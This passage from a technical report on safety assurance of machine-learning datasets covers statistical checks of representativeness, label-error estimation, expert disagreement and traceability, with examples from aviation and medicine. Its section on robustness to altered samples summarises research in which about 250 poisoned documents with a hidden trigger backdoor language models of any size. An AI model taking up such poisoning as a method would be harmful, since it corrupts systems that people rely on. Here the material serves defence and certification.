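This works for the upper end of the range but can fail for the lower end. Suppose 30% of the test scenarios have rain, the prior says 40%, and 20 of 100 observed trips were rainy. The estimated share of rain is 24% if n₀ is 25 and 36% if n₀ is 400. Both are 6 points from the test share, so the range appears to be exactly 6 points. But if n₀ is 100, the estimate is 30% and the distance is zero. A pass depends on the upper end, so the mistake is harmless for safety, but readers may mistake a narrow range for certainty. The range also covers only uncertainty about the prior. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 observations leave a margin of about 14 points in the rain share at 95% confidence, which a cautious team would add.

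### Why goodness-of-fit tests give the wrong kind of answer

For simple parameters such as altitude or image brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests. The chi-squared test compares the count Oₖ in each bin with the count the target predicts:

χ² = Σ (Oₖ − nqₖ)² / (nqₖ).

If the data are independent draws from the target, χ² rarely exceeds a known limit, which is 7.81 for four bins at the usual 5% significance level. If χ² is larger, the engineer rejects the hypothesis that the data came from the target. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works similarly but needs no bins, because it uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

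EASA also names the Z-test, which in its usual form compares only averages. It can't distinguish intruders spread evenly from 1,000 feet below to 1,000 feet above from intruders split equally between those two extremes. According to *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025), a true statistical distance must be zero only when the two distributions are identical, and the difference between two averages doesn't meet this condition.

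All of these tests check whether the data could have come from exactly the target distribution. A safety engineer needs to know whether the data are close enough to it, and the two questions can have opposite answers. The target for the camera images was 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights.

| Number of images | Observed shares | Total variation | χ² | Result at 5% |
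|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50%, 30%, 16%, 4% | 10 points | 3.45 | not rejected |
| 1,970,000 | 40.2%, 30.0%, 19.9%, 9.9% | 0.2 points | 49 | rejected |

The small dataset passes with less than half the rainy nights it should have. If its source has the same shares as the dataset, the test would reject a sample of 50 less than a third of the time, so passing is weak evidence of a match. The large dataset matches the operating distribution almost perfectly but fails, because χ² grows in proportion to n when the shares are fixed, so a team could improve its chances of passing by collecting less data.

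The upper bound U(D) from the template avoids both errors. For independent draws and four conditions, the margin at 95% confidence is 23.7 points with 50 images and about 0.1 points with 1.97 million. The small dataset's source could be almost 34 points from the target, so it fails under any reasonable tolerance. The large dataset's source is within 0.4 points and passes easily. With this bound, more data make it easier for a good source to pass.

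EASA and Collins Aerospace had already encountered these problems in a joint project. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, concerns a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. The project mainly demonstrated formal methods, with statistics to support the check on data quality. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides from the following month, includes assessing representativeness among the challenges of assuring machine learning.

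According to *Coverage-Driven Verification*, the ForMuLA team compared the durations of individual flight regimes with normal distributions prescribed in the operating domain. They used four statistical tests, mainly chi-squared but also others such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov. The team reported that a test could reject data that visually matched the target. They could change the result by choosing another significance level, but would have to justify that choice. Small or empty bins and the limited dataset also made the test less reliable. The team showed that a representativeness check can fit into an aviation development process, but only for a single simple feature and with a pass-or-fail test.

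### The DLR study of 1.97 million rows

The DLR researchers had the opposite problem of too much data, with 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters from VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS. The time to closest approach, τ, matched its target almost perfectly, but the chi-squared test rejected the match however many bins they chose, which they attribute to the size of the dataset. They don't discuss the further problem of dependence between rows. The test assumes independent draws, but successive rows record the same two aircraft moments apart, so its results would be unreliable even for a smaller dataset.

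They replaced the test with two measures of how large the difference is. One is the KL divergence, with empty bins set to one in a million. The other is Cramér's V, which the paper defines for this purpose as

V = √(χ²/n).

Dividing by n removes the effect of sample size. A KL divergence below 0.05 counts as excellent, below 0.15 as good, and 0.50 or above as a fail. The corresponding limits for V are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The researchers describe these limits as engineering guidance, since EASA sets none. A parameter passes if every bin contains a record and both measures are within tolerance, for example "good" or better.

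The table gives six of the eight published results. The last column is V recalculated on the assumption, explained below, that the published values contain an extra division.

| Parameter | Bins filled | KL divergence | V as published | V recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) | 1.67 (fail) |
| VerticalCAS: ownship's vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) | 2.35 (fail) |
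| VerticalCAS: τ | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) | 0.013 (excellent) |
| HCAS: distance to intruder | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) | 0.21 (moderate) |
| HCAS: bearing of intruder | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) | 2.77 (fail) |
| HCAS: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) | 5.54 (fail) |

Empty bins can't fully explain the conflicting results for relative altitude, although the researchers attribute the conflict to them because the KL divergence is very sensitive to empty bins. If V is 0.1682, then χ²/n is its square, about 0.028. An empty bin with target share q adds q to χ²/n, so the empty bins can hold at most 2.8% of the target in total. Even if a single empty bin held all of that, the KL divergence would be only about 0.26. No other arrangement of the rows raises it above 0.3, so the published KL divergence of 1.0382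 is incompatible with the published V under the paper's formula.

The likely cause is an extra division by the number of bins minus one. The paper's discussion mentions dividing by the "degrees of freedom", which is 99 for 100 bins, but the formula omits this step. The distance to the intruder supports this explanation. When two distributions are close, χ²/n is roughly twice the KL divergence, or 0.047 here, so the printed formula would give a V of 0.22. The extra division gives 0.022, close to the published 0.0212. The value of τ for HCAS fits equally well, but the intruder's speed, which has 20 bins, fits neither version.

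If this is right, multiplying the 100-bin values by √99 restores the V that the formula defines. Relative altitude then changes from "good" to "fail", so the two measures agree, though it would have failed anyway because of its empty bins. The correction matters more for the distance to the intruder, which fills every bin and passes both measures as published. Its recalculated V is only "moderate", so it would no longer pass under the "good or better" rule.

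The two scales are also inconsistent. For similar distributions, the KL divergence is roughly V²/2, so the limit of 0.05 for an excellent KL divergence corresponds to a V of about 0.32, which is poor on the other scale. A project that uses both measures should derive both limits from a single tolerance.

The 89.65% in the coverage column must come from a different division of the range, because a share of 100 bins would be a whole percentage.

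How lenient is "excellent"? Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence into a limit on total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

For a KL divergence of 0.05, the limit is √0.025, or about 16 points, and real distributions can come close to it. If the target is half day and half night, a dataset with 65% day and 35% night differs from the target by 15 points, but its KL divergence is only 0.047. In the camera example, the share of rainy nights could fall from 10% to 3.2%, with the other conditions scaled up to compensate, and the dataset would still rate as excellent. That may be acceptable for some components, but a reader would have no reason to suspect it from the rating "excellent".

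Changing the limits would not correct a poor target distribution. The researchers assumed that relative altitude follows a broad normal distribution across the whole range of ±2,800 feet, but most of the data lie within 500 feet of zero. They acknowledge that realistic encounters also concentrate near small altitude differences, so the target may be partly responsible for the failure, and they recommend replacing it with one based on surveillance data. The normal target for the ownship's vertical rate is also doubtful. They chose it because aircraft usually fly at stable climb or descent rates, but that would suggest several separate peaks. The simulated ownship also follows the advisories, which creates more peaks and makes the distribution of vertical rates depend partly on the system the data are meant to test.

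The excellent result for τ confirms that the recorder worked but provides very little information about traffic. The researchers chose a uniform target for τ in HCAS because recording an encounter at regular intervals produces roughly uniform times, and they expected the same in VerticalCAS.

### Matching every parameter but not the combinations

The DLR study compares one parameter at a time, which can miss a serious mismatch. Both columns of shares below have 70% fine weather, 30% rain, 60% day and 40% night.

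| Condition | Target | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 30% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 40% |
| Rain, day | 20% | 30% |
| Rain, night | 10% | 0% |

The dataset's distributions of weather and time of day each match the target exactly, so any distance measured on one parameter alone is zero. But the joint distributions are 20 points apart, and the dataset has no rainy nights.

The same thing can happen in VerticalCAS. Suppose that in the target distribution the intruder is above the ownship half the time, and the ownship climbs half the time and descends otherwise, regardless of where the intruder is. A dataset can match both proportions even if the ownship always descends when the intruder is above and climbs when it is below. But the aircraft are then moving apart in every record, so the dataset contains none of the converging encounters that the system is meant to resolve.

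The researchers cover combinations only in their separate completeness check. That check would detect that rainy nights were missing, but a single image of one would satisfy it, and neither check would detect a share of rainy nights far below 10%. A team therefore has to compare joint shares for any parameters that interact.

Estimating joint shares requires much more data. The Hoeffding bound used for the camera images requires about 1,100 independent observations to estimate the shares of four conditions within 5 points at 95% confidence. For 32 conditions, it requires about 5,000. For the 76,416 admissible cells of the VerticalCAS grid, it would require about 10.6 million. Each of these observations would have to come from a separate encounter, rather than from successive seconds of a few encounters.

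Engineers can reduce the number of values they need to estimate by assuming that some factors don't affect each other. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use five factors with two values each, which gives 32 combinations. In their example, road type influences weather and speed, and time of day influences traffic. With only these links, eight numbers instead of 31 determine all 32 shares. However, the model then treats weather and time of day as independent. It can't represent a dataset that has both rain and night but no rainy nights, so applying it to the dataset as well as the target could hide this gap. It is safer to calculate the dataset's shares by counting and use the assumptions only for the target.

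A practical compromise is to compare joint shares for small groups of linked parameters, such as altitude, vertical rates and time in VerticalCAS. Engineers must then justify treating the groups as independent of each other.

### Images and distribution discriminators

Even the joint distribution of every listed parameter leaves out most of what a photograph records, but engineers can start with the parameters they know. Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft's positions, the airports and the runway's position in the image for LARD, a set of runway images made largely with Google Earth Studio. *LARD* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that the runway centres are evenly distributed around the middle of the frame in the training and test sets. In the real footage they lie slightly towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were placed in the cockpits.

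Using only a simple plot, this comparison found a difference that a detector might be sensitive to, but it doesn't establish that the images are representative. The airports come from all over the world and provide varied runways and landscapes, but a representative set would include each airport in proportion to its landings. Spreading positions evenly also doesn't match the operating distribution, because airliners on a normal approach stay close to the intended path.

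EASA accepts that parameters of this kind may be "too shallow" for images and describes an alternative called a distribution discriminator. This is any function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution, which must be high for datasets that do and low for those that don't. Engineers can check that a discriminator does this without labels, since they only need to know where the images came from.

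One way to build a discriminator is to train a classifier to tell the dataset's images from images taken in real operation. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

(1 + TV) / 2.

If a classifier correctly identifies which distribution new images came from 60% of the time, with half the images drawn from each, the total variation distance between the two distributions must be at least 20 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. This test is useful because it can find a mismatch without anyone listing the relevant parameters in advance.

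A classifier that does no better than guessing proves much less, because a better one might still find a difference. The method therefore gives a lower bound on the distance, whereas a representativeness requirement needs an upper bound. The second condition on a discriminator has a similar weakness. Engineers can only show that the discriminator rejects the cases they thought to try, such as fog, night or the wrong camera. It can also reject a good dataset because of a harmless difference, such as file compression, so experts have to look at the images behind each rejection.

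Kernel distances compare averages of features instead. A feature map φ, often taken from a trained neural network, turns each image into a list of numbers, and the distance is

‖average of φ(x) over the dataset − average of φ(x) over operation‖.

Some kernels use infinitely many features, and for those the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. With a limited set of features from one network, the distance can be zero even for very different images, just as a Z-test can fail to detect a difference in spread.

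Neither approach has become a standard measure. The consortium behind EASA's MLEAP project identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but none of the tools it tested isolated even some of them.

Random selection of landings is the best evidence that images are representative, because on average it preserves the proportions even of features that nobody listed. A discriminator can then help check whether something went wrong, such as a camera failing in cold weather. Synthetic images don't come from randomly selected landings, so the team needs real images to compare them with.

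### Making a dataset both representative and complete

Random selection can leave too few examples of rare conditions. If a condition occurs 0.1% of the time, 10,000 randomly selected records contain about 10 examples on average, and roughly 3% of such datasets contain fewer than five. Even if the component handles 10 examples correctly, that rules out only failure rates above about 26% in that condition, at 95% confidence.

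A representativeness check won't reveal that a rare condition is missing from the data. If the condition should account for ten of 10,000 records, removing all ten changes the total variation distance by only 0.1 percentage points. Adding extra examples distorts the proportions, as with the images of dense fog. If the condition makes up 1,000 of the 10,000 records, the distance from the target is 9.9 percentage points.

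The simplest solution is to keep separate datasets. One set of 10,000 records follows the target distribution, and another contains 1,000 records of the rare condition. The team passes or fails each set against its own reference. It must report the two results separately, because pooling the records would make the proportions wrong again. The team also needs the authority to agree that the pair counts as the test set, since EASA asks for both properties in each of the training, validation and test sets.

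In stratified sampling, the team divides the operating domain into groups, called strata, and decides how many records to draw from each. It then combines the results using the target shares:

overall failure rate = Σ qₛfₛ,

where qₛ is the target share of stratum s and fₛ is the failure rate measured there. Suppose the component fails on 9 of 9,000 ordinary records and 100 of 1,000 rare ones. The plain average is 1.09%. The stratified estimate is 0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 10%, or about 0.11%, nearly ten times lower. The team also learns that the component fails 10% of the time in the rare condition, which 10 examples would hardly have shown.

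Reweighting applies the same idea to data that already exist. Each record under condition k gets the weight qₖ/pₖ, so a rare record in this example counts as 0.01 and an ordinary one as 1.11. This is effective when the data contain too much of something. It is much less reliable when they contain too little. Suppose a condition should make up 10% of the data but supplies only 10 of 10,000 records. Each of those records must count 100 times, and the set is then about as informative as 925 unweighted records, according to the usual formula

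effective size = (Σw)² / Σw².

Reweighting can't help with a condition that has no records. It also makes the distance between the chosen shares zero by construction, so a zero distance doesn't show whether the records within each condition are typical. For example, the 10 records could all come from one flight.

Stratified sampling is the best choice when the team controls collection, as it does with the VerticalCAS simulator. Separate datasets suit recordings from service, where a random sample also preserves the proportions of unlisted factors. Reweighting alone is a fallback for data that the team can't collect again.

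With weights, one test set can satisfy both requirements. If p_w is the distribution of the weighted records, the requirement becomes

TV(p_w, q) ≤ ε, and n_b ≥ m for every cell b that matters.

The weighted shares determine representativeness, and the unweighted counts n_b determine completeness. The team has to fix the weights from the target distribution before seeing any test results, because otherwise it could choose weights that hide failures.

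Training data may need a different reference distribution. Developers often want rare conditions to appear more often in training than in operation, and weighting those records down to 0.01 would undo much of the benefit. A project can instead define a separate target distribution for training, with perhaps 10% of the records from the rare condition, and justify that choice by the model's performance on the validation data.

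## Correctness: label errors, measurement errors and tampering

A dataset is correct if its inputs and labels match what they are meant to record, within a stated error rate. A dataset can cover the operating domain in the right proportions and still contain incorrect records. To check correctness, a team needs a reference for each record, and for many labels that reference is also a person's judgment.

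### Label error and measurement error

The label error rate of a dataset with n records is

e(D) = (1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ ≠ yᵢ*],

where yᵢ is the recorded label and yᵢ* is the ground truth. Despite its name, the ground truth is whatever a stated procedure returns, such as a biopsy result or the majority answer of five trained people who follow written instructions. The instructions have to settle odd cases. When Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled a famous image collection, they had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. A requirement that "at most 1% of labels shall be wrong" doesn't name a procedure, so two honest auditors can reach different verdicts.

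VerticalCAS avoids this problem, because a program can compare every label with the score table and report the exact error rate.

Measurement error is the recorded value minus the true value of a physical quantity, such as altitude. The glossary in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) defines accuracy as how close a measured value is to the true one, but the main table of properties defines accuracy as having enough detail for the intended use. A project should use the glossary's definition, because an altitude of 12,437.6 feet is detailed but may still be off by 200 feet.

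A requirement for measurements should limit both the share of large errors and the average error:

(1/n) Σ 1[|zᵢ − zᵢ*| > t] ≤ ε and |(1/n) Σ (zᵢ − zᵢ*)| ≤ b.

If t is 50 feet, an altimeter that always reads 40 feet too high passes the first condition, and only the second can detect the error. Engineers should derive the limits from the system's task. In VerticalCAS, an error of 150 feet per minute in a vertical rate changes the vertical separation predicted for 40 seconds ahead by 100 feet, which can make a near mid-air collision look safe. Nobody knows the true value exactly, so engineers compare the records with readings from a more accurate instrument, whose own error must be small compared with t.

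### What one average rate hides

Suppose a team has 100,000 camera images in the target proportions, and 1,000 of the labels are wrong.

| Condition | Images | Wrong labels, spread evenly | Wrong labels, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Fine, night | 30,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Rain, day | 20,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Rain, night | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

The label error rate is 1% in both cases, but in the last column 10% of the labels for rainy nights are wrong. If those errors have a common cause, such as annotators overlooking pedestrians in dark coats, a detector trained on the images will probably overlook them too. A requirement should therefore limit the error rate in every condition that matters, as well as the average. Even these limits may not reveal tampering. An attacker who changes 20 well-chosen labels on rainy-night images adds only 0.02 percentage points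 to the average and 0.2 points to the rainy-night rate.

*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in widely used driving datasets, concentrated in fast-moving objects. A rotating laser scanner takes about 100 milliseconds to complete a sweep, during which a car at motorway speed travels 3 metres. The datasets assign every object in a sweep to a single moment, but the annotators had apparently fitted the boxes to the laser points without correcting for when the laser hit each object. Some boxes were as much as 2.5 metres out of place. Parked cars have no error of this kind, so a dataset full of them could have a low average error despite large errors on fast-moving objects. When the researchers corrected the boxes, benchmark scores changed by more than a new detection method typically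 gains over its predecessor.

In medicine, errors may be concentrated in one group of patients. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, warns that if doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in one group, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate for that group.

Evenly spread errors are less dangerous, but they can still do damage that a poor test set hides. In 2020, *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* tested the effect of randomly corrupting the labels of chest X-rays. Performance fell significantly once 2% of the labels were corrupted in a dataset where a radiologist had confirmed each diagnosis by CT scan, but there was no significant fall for two public datasets even at 16%. The public test labels were probably too inaccurate to show the decline, since doctors who checked a random selection of the public labels found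 only 65% to 80% of them accurate.

### How to estimate the error rate

The most direct way to estimate the label error rate is an audit, in which experts relabel a random sample. If they find 12 wrong labels among 2,000 records, the estimated rate is 0.6%, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.97%, which is within a 1% tolerance. A sample of 300 records is enough for the same tolerance if the experts find no errors in it. To show that the rate is below 1% in each of four conditions, the team needs about 300 error-free records from each.

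The auditors make mistakes too. Let s be the share of wrong labels that an auditor catches, f the share of right labels that the auditor wrongly rejects, and a the share rejected overall. The label error rate is then

e = (a − f) / (s − f).

If an auditor catches 80% of wrong labels (s = 0.8), wrongly rejects 0.5% of right ones (f = 0.005) and rejects 1.3% of all labels, the result suggests an error rate of about 1%. The same auditor would reject 0.5% of the labels in a perfect dataset, so could hardly confirm an error rate of 0.1%. A team can measure s and f by planting records whose labels it knows to be right or wrong. Correcting for the auditor's mistakes can change the estimate substantially. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), Guo reports that a single annotator found 41% of the labels wrong in one part of an image benchmark, and estimates the share at 57% after allowing for the errors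 that the annotator missed.

Repeated annotation reduces random mistakes. If three people choose between two labels and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But as Volkov and colleagues point out, a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share. One of their photographs was labeled "Saharan horned viper" but showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical to non-experts. Even a large group of amateurs could agree on the wrong label. The researchers determined the species by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

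Statistical models can also estimate how reliable each annotator is. In the best known, the Dawid–Skene model, the probability that the true label is k, given everyone's votes, is proportional to

πₖ × Π P(vote of annotator a | true label is k),

where πₖ is the share of records whose true label is k, and the product runs over all the annotators. The computer starts from the majority labels and uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The model assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If three out of five share the same wrong rule, the calculation may well treat those three as the reliable ones and discount the two who are right. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, notes that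 models of this family can overstate accuracy when their assumptions fail.

None of these calculations can show that the labels annotators agree on are correct. In *Development of a Deep-Learning Model for Automated Detection and Quantification of Bleeding*, five surgeons assessed bleeding in 60 images from spine operations. Their average overlap score was 0.66, where 1 means identical outlines. The score rose to 0.78 when the researchers kept only the three most consistent surgeons. Selecting surgeons for their agreement is bound to raise the score, and the increase is no evidence that the other two were wrong.

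Agreement can also be partly circular. According to a commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, the ground truth in that study was the majority opinion of the radiologists and the AI system under test, so the system was partly scored against its own answers. Showing annotators a suggested label has a similar but weaker effect. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, found that for some kinds of object, annotators who saw a proposed label chose it more often than those who saw none. An auditor should therefore answer before seeing the existing label.

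### Error rates in well-known datasets

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. The rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches. They used a trained model to flag suspicious labels and asked five people to look at each one. This takes less work than checking every label, but it gives only a lower bound on the error rate, because nobody checks the labels that the model doesn't flag.

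ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, shows how much such a method can miss. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in 5.8% of its 50,000 validation labels. Volkov and colleagues re-examined all the images and put the figure at about 12%. They also found that a third of the images show objects from several classes and 3.8% show none of the 1,000. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of an error. Guo compared Volkov's relabelling with an earlier one and found that they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. The error rate is 11.1% according to one and 15.7% according to the other, so only about 6% of the labels are wrong according to both.

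For object detection, Penquitt and colleagues had people search four datasets for objects the original annotators had missed, then collected at least 11 opinions on the class of each object. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the number of objects originally labelled. "Large and clear" objects are at least 40 pixels high, and at least 80% of the bias-corrected opinions agree on their class.

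| Dataset | Missing, all objects | Missing, large and clear | Wrong class, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (street scenes) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.1% |

Missing objects are by far the largest problem in the table, and an audit that checks only existing labels can't find any of them. The result also depends heavily on the definition used. Part of KITTI's 57.4% comes from regions that its annotators left unlabelled on purpose. But the stricter definition isn't obviously the right one for safety, because an adult 30 metres away is about 40 pixels high in KITTI's camera, and a car travelling at 80 kilometres per hour needs more than 30 metres to stop.

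Some labels in medical datasets can't simply be counted as right or wrong, because experts disagree about them. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists independently checked labels in a sample of 120 images from two public collections. In most of the cases where they disagreed, one accepted the disease on the label and the other saw no disease or couldn't make it out.

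### When experts disagree

In dermatology, cases on which experts disagree can outnumber those on which they agree. Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, report that panels of three dermatologists were unanimous in 29.5% of cases from clinics, while all three gave different diagnoses in 40.7%. The AI system's accuracy fell from 82% on the unanimous cases to 63% on those with no agreement. These figures don't show how much of the fall comes from harder cases and how much from less reliable reference diagnoses.

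*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons why annotators disagree. Annotators may be careless or inexperienced, in which case better training or more annotators will help. Alternatively, a photograph of the skin may not contain enough information to decide, in which case more opinions about it won't settle the disagreement. A biopsy might, but *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that even microscopic examination of tissue, the usual gold standard for skin disease, achieves only moderate agreement.

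Majority voting hides disagreement among experts. Suppose that for each of 100 patients, 60% of dermatologists would diagnose eczema and 40% a lymphoma that resembles it. With enough votes per patient, every label becomes "eczema", and a model that always answers "eczema" scores 100%. If the votes reflect the real odds, about 40 of those patients have lymphoma, but none of them are labelled as having it. Merging data from different hospitals makes this worse, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), because each hospital has its own labelling conventions and the combined labels no longer show which hospital's conventions were used.

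A dataset can instead record a probability for each diagnosis. Let λᵢ(k) be the share of qualified experts who would give answer k to case i. A record is correct if its stored shares lie within a total variation distance t of λᵢ. The model's score is the average of λᵢ(f(xᵢ)), which is the chance that a randomly chosen expert agrees with the model. In the example, the model that always answers "eczema" now scores 60%. Stutz and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the shares themselves, since a few votes give only a rough estimate of them. They found that the usual single-label evaluation severely overestimated performance, and that scores changed by several percentage points depending on how far they trusted the annotators.

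Agreement of this kind still depends on who the experts are and how they work. Olayinka studied 1,144 locations in breast-tissue images, using one fixed AI system and five readers, who worked once without algorithmic suggestions and once with them. The readers agreed with the system about 55% of the time in both conditions. In a fifth of the cases, a reader agreed with the system in one condition but not the other, but these changes cancelled out. Different statistical assumptions gave estimates of agreement from 41% to 65%.

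A safety team should first ask which expert disagreements affect the decision the system has to make. Dermatologists who can't agree on the disease may still agree that the patient needs an urgent biopsy. If the system only has to decide whether the patient needs one, a single ground truth may exist. If there is no single ground truth, the team can show that the system agrees with experts, but it shouldn't call that agreement accuracy.

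### Why 1% wrong labels cannot confirm 1 failure in 10,000

Suppose a pedestrian detector may fail on at most 1 image in 10,000, and the team tests it on 100,000 images, of which 1% have wrong labels. A perfect detector disagrees with 1,000 labels. A detector that just meets the target makes 10 real mistakes and disagrees with about 1,010. The team could tell the two detectors apart only if it knew the number of wrong labels almost exactly.

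Let d be the observed rate of disagreement with the labels. The detector's true failure rate on these images lies between

|d − e| and d + e.

If d is 1.01% and e is 1%, the failure rate could be anything from 0.01%, which is the limit, to 2.01%. If the detector agreed with every label, it would have repeated all 1,000 label errors, and its failure rate would be exactly 1%, a hundred times the limit. Adding more images doesn't help if 1% of their labels are also wrong.

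The team can make progress by asking experts to recheck every disagreement, because label errors are common among a good model's apparent failures. Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, compared with 11.1% of all images. Rechecking would reveal the 10 real mistakes, but not the images on which the detector and the label agree but are both wrong. Such shared errors are likely if the same annotators labelled the training data, and Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones do. To show at 95% confidence that shared errors affect fewer than 1 image in 10,000, experts would have to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen agreements and find no shared errors, while making practically no mistakes themselves.

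### Robustness to k altered samples

A team can rarely prove that nobody has poisoned its training data by altering them on purpose, but it can sometimes prove that a small amount of poisoning would make no difference. If T is the training algorithm and T(D) the model it produces from the dataset D, the output for an input x is robust to k altered samples when

T(D′)(x) = T(D)(x)

for every dataset D′ made by replacing at most k records of D with anything at all. This is a property of the data, the training algorithm and the input together, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the data alone. It also works backwards. If an attacker has already altered up to k records, the guarantee means that training on the clean data would have given the same output. Whether that output is right is a separate question.

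One way to obtain such a guarantee is to divide the training data into a fixed number of parts, such as 101, train a separate model on each, and take a majority vote. Replacing one record affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If 70 models choose "do not climb" and 31 choose "clear of conflict", altering 19 records could at worst make the result 51 to 50. The "do not climb" advisory is therefore certified against any alteration of up to 19 records. This assumes that training is repeatable, with any random choices fixed in advance.

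Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model trains on only about 1% of it. A rare condition with 1,000 examples supplies about 10 to each model. Using fewer parts improves the individual models but lowers the largest k that the vote can certify.

Other methods do not split the training data. Some, including *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), bound how far an attacker who alters a few records could move the model's parameters, then check whether the output could change within those bounds. The bounds are usually looser than necessary, so many robust outputs fail the check. The method in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) is sound and complete, meaning that it certifies an output if and only if no attacker could change it. Exact answers take a lot of computation, however. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*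 (2025) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than neural networks. No known method solves every large NP-complete problem in reasonable time, so the paper gives upper and lower bounds instead.

The k needed to poison a language model appears to stay nearly constant as the model and its training set grow, so a larger training set gives less protection than it would if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage. Earlier researchers mostly expressed poisoning as a percentage. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reported that altering 0.001% of a language model's training data was enough for a simple attack, and left open how the size of the model affects the result. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic,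 the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish after a hidden trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

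The exact number may not carry over to an image detector or a small collision-avoidance network, but the result is a strong reason to state the tolerance for tampering as a count. A random audit is very unlikely to find so few poisoned documents. If the other documents in the largest dataset were about as long as the poisoned ones, an audit of 2,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including any of the 250. Certification by voting is also impractical for that dataset. Certifying an output against 250 alterations requires the winning answer to lead by at least 501 votes, so the team would have to train at least 501 models, each on a tiny share of the data.

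Tests on ordinary data won't reveal the change either, because the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger. The remaining defence is to control who can change the data. VerticalCAS developers can regenerate every training record from the score table and compare the files, so they have to protect only the table and the program that reads it.

### Traceability

The same idea gives a definition of traceability. A dataset D is traceable to source files S if there is a recorded sequence of operations o₁, …, oₘ such that

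oₘ(… o₂(o₁(S))) = D.

EASA requires traceability from dataset to source to be unambiguous, include the intermediate data, and consist of operations that the applicant can show to be reproducible. Engineers usually store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does. They can then repeat the operations and check whether the hashes match, which gives a yes-or-no answer without a confidence level. Human judgements can't be rerun in this way, so the team should keep the annotators' original answers as source files, together with the instructions, the dates and each annotator's identity code. Version control also matters, and the JARVIS project's *JARVIS D 5.4 Whitepaper on Dataset Creation* (2026), from European research on digital assistants for aviation, emphasises it along with traceability.

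An unbroken record shows where the data came from, but not whether they are true. If an altimeter reads 200 feet too high, every later file will preserve the error. Repeating the process that produced the driving datasets would also reproduce their misplaced boxes. A fingerprint can reveal only changes made after someone calculates it, so it can't show that an attacker altered a web page before the developers downloaded it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's definition of integrity, data that are "correct, true and unaltered", therefore requires two kinds of evidence. Fingerprints can show that data are unaltered, but showing that they are true takes an audit or a better instrument.

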